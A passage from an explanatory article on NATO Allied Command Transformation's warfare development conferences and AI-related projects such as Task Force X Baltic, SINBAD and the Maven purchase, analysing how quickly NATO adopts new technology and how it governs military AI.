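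According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, the delegates found the draft "on the right track" and gave specific feedback on all its main parts. ACT then changed the problem statement to reflect "constant technological change". The edit was small, but it is one of the few publicly recorded cases of the conference altering a specific NATO text. Lieutenant General David Julazadeh, who led the discussion, said that NATO should perhaps revise the concept every five to seven years, since nobody can foresee 2040 accurately. NATO C2COE's *Cross Domain Command Concept Workshop 5* describes one of a series of meetings at which a project team and outside experts also developed the text.

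NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Orchestrating Transformation* (2025) reports that the Military Committee was reviewing the concept in August 2025, about twenty months after the conference. The command's *Interoperability* (2026) lists Cross-Domain Command among the conceptual work of 2025. The C2COE taught it that spring at defence universities in the Czech Republic and Sweden, where the workshop ended with a wargame (NATO C2COE, 2026).

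No known public source gives a date on which the members approved the concept. The title "Alliance Concept for Cross-Domain Command", now in common use, does not show that they approved it, because NATO C2COE's *Command & Control in the Digital Age* (2025) used it in the year of the review. NATO's affiliated centres still treat the concept as established. The network described in the concept has also come closer to official policy. In November 2026 NATO (2026) released its first alliance-wide strategy for 5G, 6G and satellite communications, which it expects to improve "AI-based command and situational awareness".

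### TALOS and the trouble with inviting industry

The fourth syndicate discussed TALOS, ACT's project for making experiments and wargames a permanent activity. ACT described NATO's exercises as mainly computer-assisted tests of headquarters and troops, with little room for companies. Member states were running more and more trials of their own, but had no common place to plan them or share the results.

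ACT also saw "financial and legal impediments" to bringing companies together with soldiers when NATO is not buying anything. The report does not list them, but some are easy to imagine. If a small firm brings a new drone to an exercise, someone has to pay for the trip and be liable if the drone hits a ship. The firm and NATO have to agree who owns the recordings. If NATO later buys such drones, competitors may complain that the firm had an unfair advantage.

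TALOS had four parts: a revised legal framework for companies, a better way of funding their participation, new procedures for coordination, and a shared data platform with a rolling five-year plan of experiments. ACT asked the delegates whether their countries would contribute data from their own trials. Lanata had raised the same question in 2018. The report gives no answer and includes no conclusions from this syndicate.

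NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Allies Advance Maritime Innovation through Dynamic Messenger 2025* (2025) reports that the command first used the TALOS software in September 2025, in a naval exercise off Portugal, to collect data and draw lessons from it with the help of AI. *TALOS Exonaut*, by the software's supplier, 4C Strategies, compares that exercise and its sister event with the year before.

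| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Spreadsheets and email | Mobile app, with AI that finds themes and writes summaries |
| Participants | Over 1,400 | Over 2,000 |
| Uncrewed systems | 90 | 260 |
| Survey reports on the experiments | 7 | More than 600 |

The exercise grew, but not nearly enough to explain the rise from seven reports to 600, so the app very probably made reporting much easier. However, the figures come from the seller and only count forms, so they can't be used to judge whether the AI's summaries were correct or whether NATO bought or rejected anything because of them. No known public account shows that ACT has completed either the legal framework or the funding model. The software was probably the easier half of the project, since ACT could order it from a supplier, while new rules on money and liability need the members' agreement.

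### Western rules on AI, and fighting without it

The first syndicate's findings include one sentence on the ethics of military AI, which states that "ethical, legal and moral regulations of AI in the West" can constrain the use of new capabilities in war and in "peacetime". The report does not attribute the remark to anyone or recommend loosening the rules.

NATO had set its own rules two years earlier, when its defence ministers adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 with six principles of responsible use. AI must be lawful, and humans must remain responsible and accountable for it. People should be able to understand how a system works and trace how it reached a result. The system must be reliable, with developers testing it for clearly defined uses, and governable, so that operators can notice unintended behaviour and switch it off. Developers and users must also reduce unintended bias.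 The revised strategy of 2024 kept all six principles and added plans for a network of testing facilities across the alliance.

The delegates' concern is partly justified. An opponent who skips the testing can use a new system sooner and improve it in combat. Many neural networks are hard for even their designers to explain, so a strict demand for explanations could exclude some of the most capable models. In missile defence, a person may not have time to examine each recommendation. National rules also differ, so one coalition member could refuse to supply data to a system that another has authorised.

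But most of the principles require things that a commander would want anyway. If the software in the launcher example mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher, a faster attack kills the wrong people sooner. A traceable system lets the staff find the image it misread and correct the fault before the next strike. The law of war would still apply if NATO dropped its AI principles. Members will also be more willing to share their data if they trust how others use it. In Copenhagen, two months before the Norfolk conference, ACT's background paper stated that responsible use "must be paramount" before NATO forces adopt AI-assisted decisions.

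The remark is true in the sense that any worthwhile rule constrains somebody, but the report gives no example of a useful system that the rules have delayed or prevented. Without one, the case for relaxing the rules is weak. NATO's principles are also less strict than they sound. The strategy calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgment and understanding, and each country can decide what is appropriate.

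The same syndicate said that soldiers should learn to use the new technology, but warned that forces must also "be robust" without it when an enemy disrupts their surroundings. In the launcher example, an opponent who jams the satellite link takes away the images and any AI that depends on them. This risk is perhaps the best argument for the mission command in the Cross-Domain Command Concept, because a unit that knows what its commander wants can carry on when the network fails. It also means that AI costs more than its purchase price, since troops have to practise every important task both with and without the system.

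## Speed, experiments and faster delivery, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 the conference focused less on the battlefield of 2040 and more on how quickly NATO could put new equipment into use. The change came with a new host, Admiral Pierre Vandier of the French navy, who succeeded Lavigne as SACT in September 2024. By his second conference, ACT had taken two projects from idea to working trial within months, and it presented them as examples to follow. Buying such systems and learning to use them across the alliance have taken longer.

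### The conference of 2024

The 2024 conference took place from 8 to 10 December under the theme "Outpacing and Sharpening the Edge". Delegates discussed a study of future forces, new concepts for command and control, and lessons from earlier attempts to deliver equipment faster. They also took part in simulations. NATO Allied Command Transformation emphasized Sky Fortress, which it called one of its most advanced experiments.

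ACT's conference page does not describe the experiment, but it is probably connected to a Ukrainian network, also called Sky Fortress, that listens for drones. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s Innovative Sky Fortress System Successfully Counters Russian Drones*, each Ukrainian sensor consists of a microphone and a mobile phone on a six-foot pole. About 9,500 of them send data to a central system, which processes it and alerts gun crews on tablets. The sensors cost $400 to $500 each, or less than $5 million in total. Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* reported that representatives of 11 NATO countries watched the network track simulated drones and cruise missiles at a private demonstration on a training ground in Europe.

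The delegates also discussed wargames, which NATO Allied Command Transformation's summary, *NATO’s 2024 Alliance Warfare Development Conference* (2024), calls "evidence-based tools for real-time strategy". A wargame can show where a plan breaks down or which decision the players put off for too long, but not whether the equipment in it would work in the field. If the rules assume that a sensor hears nine drones out of ten, the players will find it useful whether or not it works, so that figure has to come from a field trial. In April 2025, ACT described experiments with generative AI that writes scenarios and plays both sides. This makes games easier to repeat, although an AI opponent may behave quite differently from a Russian general.

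AI appears once in ACT's 2024 takeaways, in a sentence about NATO's mindset shifting from reacting to change to driving it. Nobody can check that claim, whereas the 2017 recommendation at least listed the kinds of software NATO should adopt.

### Vandier's four cycles

The conference's theme in December 2025 was "Winning the Adaptation Race". Lieutenant General Remigijus Baltrėnas, head of the International Military Staff, said there that current wars were driven by data and "unforgiving to so called slow-adapters" (NATO, 2025). Vandier asked delegates to start from the result a country needs and work backwards to the fastest way of getting it.

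The fullest account of Vandier's keynote is NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Alliance Warfare Development Conference 2025 Advances Speed, Agility, and Continuous Adaptation* (2025). He described several "loops" (repeating cycles) that NATO has to speed up at the same time. A ship that slows down suspiciously above an undersea cable can illustrate them.

- *Observe, orient, decide, act* (OODA) is the cycle of a military operation. A drone sees the ship, the staff compare its course with its usual route, a commander decides to send a patrol boat, and the boat goes. AI can help most with the first two steps, but if the nearest boat is five hours away, saving ten minutes on identification changes little.
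- *Procurement* is the cycle in which a country defines what it needs, finds the money, signs a contract and receives the equipment. At a press conference in May 2026, published by NATO, Vandier said that defining a programme used to take three or four years and delivery another four.
- *Invent, test, adopt, adapt* (ITAA) is the cycle of improvement. A company builds a better camera for the drone, sailors try it at sea, the navy takes it into service, and the company changes it when crews find faults. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants these steps to overlap so that what users learn flows back continuously.
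- *NATO's decision and coordination* covers the agreements among the members. They have to settle who pays, who may see the drone's pictures and who may give it orders.

Vandier also warned that Russia learns quickly from the battlefield and passes the lessons to its partners. He therefore wanted NATO to learn faster than its opponents as well as move faster. ACT cautioned in its review of 2025 that equipment NATO fielded quickly but without training or interoperability had proved "unsustainable and ineffective".

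### Task Force X

ACT's main example of speed was Task Force X Baltic, a fleet of uncrewed vessels and aircraft that monitors cables and shipping. It began in January 2025 alongside Baltic Sentry, NATO's operation against sabotage in the Baltic Sea. The dates below come from ACT and the trade press, including two Naval News articles, *NATO ACT deploys unmanned vehicles for surveillance in the Baltic Sea* and *NATO Tests USV Capability Integration into Operational Task Groups*.

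| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 January 2025 | ACT invites companies to bid |
| 17–20 February 2025 | NATO tries out uncrewed vessels with its naval forces off Denmark |
| March 2025 | Selection of the first four naval drones for missions in the Baltic |
| June 2025 | Three-week trial with more than 70 systems |
| November 2025 | ACT announces a second phase, led by the Baltic nations |
| February 2026 | Eight countries sign a letter of intent |
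| October 2026 | Saildrone announces a year of patrols for Sweden |

Sweden took part in the first phase, and its case shows that faster delivery depends on national procurement as well as ACT's trials. ACT needed about five months to get from the call for bids to the large trial. Another 16 months passed before Saildrone, an American company whose vessels had taken part, announced its contract with the Swedish armed forces. Halving ACT's part would have cut the 21-month total by about two and a half months, while halving the time after the trial would have cut it by eight. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Task Force X Baltic Phase II* (2025) acknowledges that "national procurement timelines remain a challenge".

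Sweden set up its own Task Force X programme during those months. Other countries may also have moved faster. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that Britain and the United States have awarded contracts to companies from the trial and that Germany has bought uncrewed systems for reconnaissance and mine clearing, but it gives no dates.

In the June trial, the systems tracked hundreds of ships a day, including Russian warships and the "shadow fleet" tankers that Russia uses to get around sanctions. On average, 75 percent of the systems were available for eight hours a day, and coverage by the uncrewed vessels cost a third as much as comparable coverage by crewed frigates. Defense News' *NATO testing Baltic Sea drones to track Russian warships, freighters* (2025) gives a slightly lower number of systems, over 60, and cites Saildrone for the account of the tracking.

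If eight hours was the most that the systems could manage, NATO would need about four of them to keep one on watch around the clock. But eight hours may only have been the length of the working day in the trial, because Sweden's contract has four vessels on duty for 360 days each, according to MarineLink's *Saildrone Selected for Baltic Sea Maritime Domain Mission with Swedish Armed Forces* (2026). ACT does not explain how it calculated the cost. The comparison with frigates applies only to surveillance, since a frigate can also stop a suspicious ship, which an uncrewed vessel with a camera cannot do. ACT makes the more modest argument that drones free frigates for other work.

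ACT says the project speeds up the use of AI in naval operations and keeps human oversight of critical ones. It does not specify what the AI did in June. Software may have steered the vessels or recognised ships in their pictures, but the published results measure the whole fleet, so they provide little evidence about the AI.

The best evidence for Task Force X is that countries have spent their own money on similar systems. Shephard's *Euronaval 2026* reports that Denmark doubled its deployment of Saildrone's vessels, although British funding remained unclear. NATO has also copied the model. In June 2026 a research ship left Italy for the High North to begin Task Force X-Arctic, which, according to NATO (2026), builds on experience from the Baltic.

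### SINBAD

AI has a clearer role in ACT's other model project, SINBAD (Smart Indicators and Warning Broad Area Detection), which uses satellite images to look for unusual military activity. ACT buys the images and analysis from Planet Labs, an American company, under a June 2025 contract. Defense Daily's *Planet Nabs NATO Award For Geospatial Intelligence* reports a "seven-figure contract" whose exact value was not disclosed.

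SINBAD is supposed to scan whole regions and show analysts where to look, according to Via Satellite's *Planet Wins New NATO Intelligence Deal* (2025). In older satellite surveillance, analysts mostly had to choose a target first. Suppose a Russian garrison usually has about forty trucks in its yard. Satellites photograph the area every day, with radar available when clouds block the cameras. The software compares each picture with earlier ones and sends an alert when it finds 150 trucks and a new fuel depot. An analyst then checks an archive going back more than nine years to see whether the garrison holds an exercise every autumn, and decides whether to warn the commanders.

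This arrangement gets around the members' reluctance to share their own data, the main obstacle at the 2018 conference. NATO uses joint funds to buy SINBAD's pictures from a company, so every member can see them without asking another for permission. The members still depend on the company to keep supplying the pictures.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's fact sheet *SINBAD* (2026) says ACT took only two months to get from the idea to a working service, and presents this as proof that NATO can adopt commercial technology rapidly. ACT's article from the same month, *NATO’s Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (2026), is more careful. It describes a pilot that should show how well such services perform, and warns against seeing it as "a finished operational answer". So almost a year after the contract, NATO was still finding out whether the alerts were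 useful.

The answer depends largely on false alarms. If the software watched 2,000 sites and wrongly flagged one percent of them each day, analysts would check 20 false alerts daily, or about 7,300 a year, to catch a handful of real ones. They might do this gladly, or they might start to ignore the system. ACT has not published SINBAD's error rates, which would be a better measure of success than the two months.

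### Why updates are slow

The delegates in 2025 said that NATO's approval and funding rules hinder projects of this kind, because the rules suit equipment that changes rarely and software needs frequent updates. In May 2026, Vandier gave a contrasting example from Ukraine, where drones carry a QR code that lets a soldier report a fault to the manufacturer. The company can then update the software within weeks or even days.

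If SINBAD started mistaking snow-covered haystacks for trucks, Planet could perhaps retrain its model in a week. But under rules written for ships and radars, NATO might first have to describe the change, estimate its cost and wait for a committee to meet. The IEA project's long wait shows how slow this process can be.

Some of these checks exist for good reasons. An update that fixes the problem with haystacks may make the model worse at finding trucks in a forest, and a careless update could let an intruder into a secret network. Magnuson (2026) reported in *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation* that Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who runs NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, told companies to "forget it" if their AI could not operate at the level of NATO Secret. NATO could shorten the wait and keep the checks by approving a budget for regular updates in advance and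 testing each update on the same set of images.

The conference report records the obstacle but no decision about it. It also mentions a procurement compromise in which countries continue to buy expensive ships and aircraft and use quickly delivered autonomous systems to fill the gaps in the meantime. If every country quickly buys its own drones, the result could be fragmentation. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs the Military Committee, said at the press conference in May 2026 that this might be the main risk now that more money was available.

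### Maven and other routes to AI

NATO's most important purchase of military AI took place outside ACT. On 25 March 2025 the NCI Agency completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, the command that runs NATO's operations. Maven combines data from many systems and uses several kinds of AI, including large language models, to help with intelligence, targeting and planning. The agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) states that the purchase took only six months from the outline of the requirement. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called this "insane by defence standards", because military software usually takes years and is out of date when it arrives.

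NATO saved time by buying Palantir's Maven without a competition. Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reported that the members agreed to buy from Palantir alone and that the system was already in use in nine NATO countries. That existing use reduced the risk of buying something that did not work. But without rival bids, outsiders cannot tell whether another product would have been better or cheaper.

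NATO bought Maven in one of the fastest purchases in its history, but learning to use the system has taken longer. ACT's Joint Warfare Centre trained some of its staff on it in August 2025, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). In March 2026, a year after the purchase, NATO was still installing it in its operational headquarters. Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* quotes Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of the Norfolk headquarters, as saying "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

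ACT's own AI tools mostly do office work. AI FELIX reads incoming documents, labels them and sends them to the right staff, which ACT says has cut processing time by 80 percent. AIDA runs on NATO's classified network and answers questions by searching for relevant documents and citing them, so readers can check the answers. In May 2026 Vandier said that ACT was also trying out Microsoft's Copilot for staff work. Office work is a reasonable place to start because mistakes in it do less harm than mistakes in targeting.

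NATO is also starting to use AI in training. In 2026, organisers used it to help prepare Steadfast Deterrence, a large exercise for headquarters. Von Butler said this was "still at a baby stage", but he expected AI to reduce the staff who assess such an exercise from as many as 250 to 20 or 30. He thought human judgment would still be necessary.

After discussions among senior officers in early 2025, Vandier also asked the chiefs of defence to nominate national Digital Transformation and Interoperability Champions, senior representatives who press their own governments to adopt common standards and digital systems. The Champions first met as a group in the summer of 2026, along with their counterparts for Federated Mission Networking. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Transformation Champions Align Efforts to Accelerate Digital Transformation* (2026) lists data sharing and ways to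 measure progress among their topics. Samantha Paarlberg, ACT's head of digital transformation, told them that the problem was "not access to technology, but the readiness to deploy it". Lanata had said much the same about data in 2018. The Champions may have a better chance of improving that readiness than a syndicate, because they work on it all year in their own countries.

### What the conference contributed

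The dates make it unlikely that the conference started any of these projects. NATO must have outlined its need for Maven around September 2024, three months before that year's meeting. Task Force X and SINBAD were running long before they were praised at the 2025 conference. By then, ACT also had another body for choosing projects. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2025) reports that on 10 September an Adoption Board, at which experts pitched ideas to Vandier, selected new projects on drone defence, targeting and AI in training, and decided to continue SINBAD and Task Force X.

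The evidence that the 2024 conference had influence is somewhat stronger. Delegates discussed faster delivery five weeks before ACT invited bids for Task Force X, and the discussions that led to the Champions followed early the next year. Delegates may have encouraged both, but no public record connects the conference to either. ACT also promoted faster delivery at other events. A month before the 2025 conference, it told more than 900 people at a forum in Bucharest that NATO had to field equipment "in months rather than years", and gave Task Force X as an example, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO–Industry Forum 2025* (2025).

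NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) said before the 2025 conference that it intended the event to feed into the chiefs of defence's discussions in January 2026. It is not publicly known which of the conference's ideas the chiefs took up, if any. The eight Baltic countries signed their letter of intent in February, but ACT had already reported in November that all of them strongly supported the second phase.

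No independent evaluation of ACT's record on speed seems to exist. The closest is an essay by David Cattler, formerly NATO's senior intelligence official. In CEPA's *NATO Summit Deliver or Die*, he argues that the alliance has plenty of innovation but lacks the ability to adopt it in all 32 countries. His argument supports Vandier's diagnosis but does not address whether ACT has helped. In May 2026, when a journalist asked Vandier about an exercise in which a Ukrainian team had repeatedly defeated Swedish forces, he replied that the nations were "late" in adopting drones and AI. His answer has some credibility because it reflects poorly on the alliance, though he attributes the delay to the members rather than to ACT.

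The next conference will take place from 7 to 9 December 2026. NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) invites senior military and civilian leaders from member and partner nations to discuss developments that will shape NATO's future military requirements, according to the registration page, *Alliance Warfare Development Conference 2026*. ACT has not publicly announced a theme or an agenda.
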